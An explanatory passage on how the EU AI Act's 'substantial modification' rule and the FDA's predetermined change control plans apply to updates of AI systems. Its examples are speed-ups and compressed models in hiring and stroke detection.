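The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment before a company sells it and again after a "substantial modification". The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

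Under this definition, a pure speed-up would not normally require a new assessment. Suppose an update halves the time needed to rank applicants and every ranking stays the same. The system's purpose and accuracy are unchanged. But speed can affect compliance with another rule, which requires effective human oversight. If staff could check 100 rankings a day and the faster system produces 1,000, they may no longer be able to oversee it properly. A quantized version could also affect compliance if it changes a few rankings, even if the average accuracy stays the same.

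The 2024 text also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A company selling a program like LEX could use this exception by describing how practice would speed up its search and which results must stay the same.

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes it as a set of targeted amendments that also give companies more time to meet some obligations. Another firm, NetLaw, says the amendments should make the Act easier to apply without altering its basic aims. Providers have to apply the definition as it stands after these amendments. The EU also plans guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification, according to a document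 on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments share information.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. For many devices, the manufacturer must make a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without submitting another (Ropes & Gray, 2024). McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that this applies even to significant changes. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

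Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and an update cuts its running time from ten minutes to one without changing any result. If doctors already wait an hour for other tests, the update probably has no significant effect on patients and would need no new submission. If doctors act on the result immediately, saving nine minutes could affect treatment. The rule covers significant effects on effectiveness, which can include improvements, so the manufacturer might then need a new submission unless its plan already covered the change.

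A plan has to describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the test requires only the same overall accuracy, a compressed version will pass even if it misses 30 strokes the original found, as long as it finds 30 that the original missed. A stricter plan could limit the number of scans on which the two versions disagree, after allowing for the disagreements that appear when the manufacturer restarts the original, and could set a time limit for each result.
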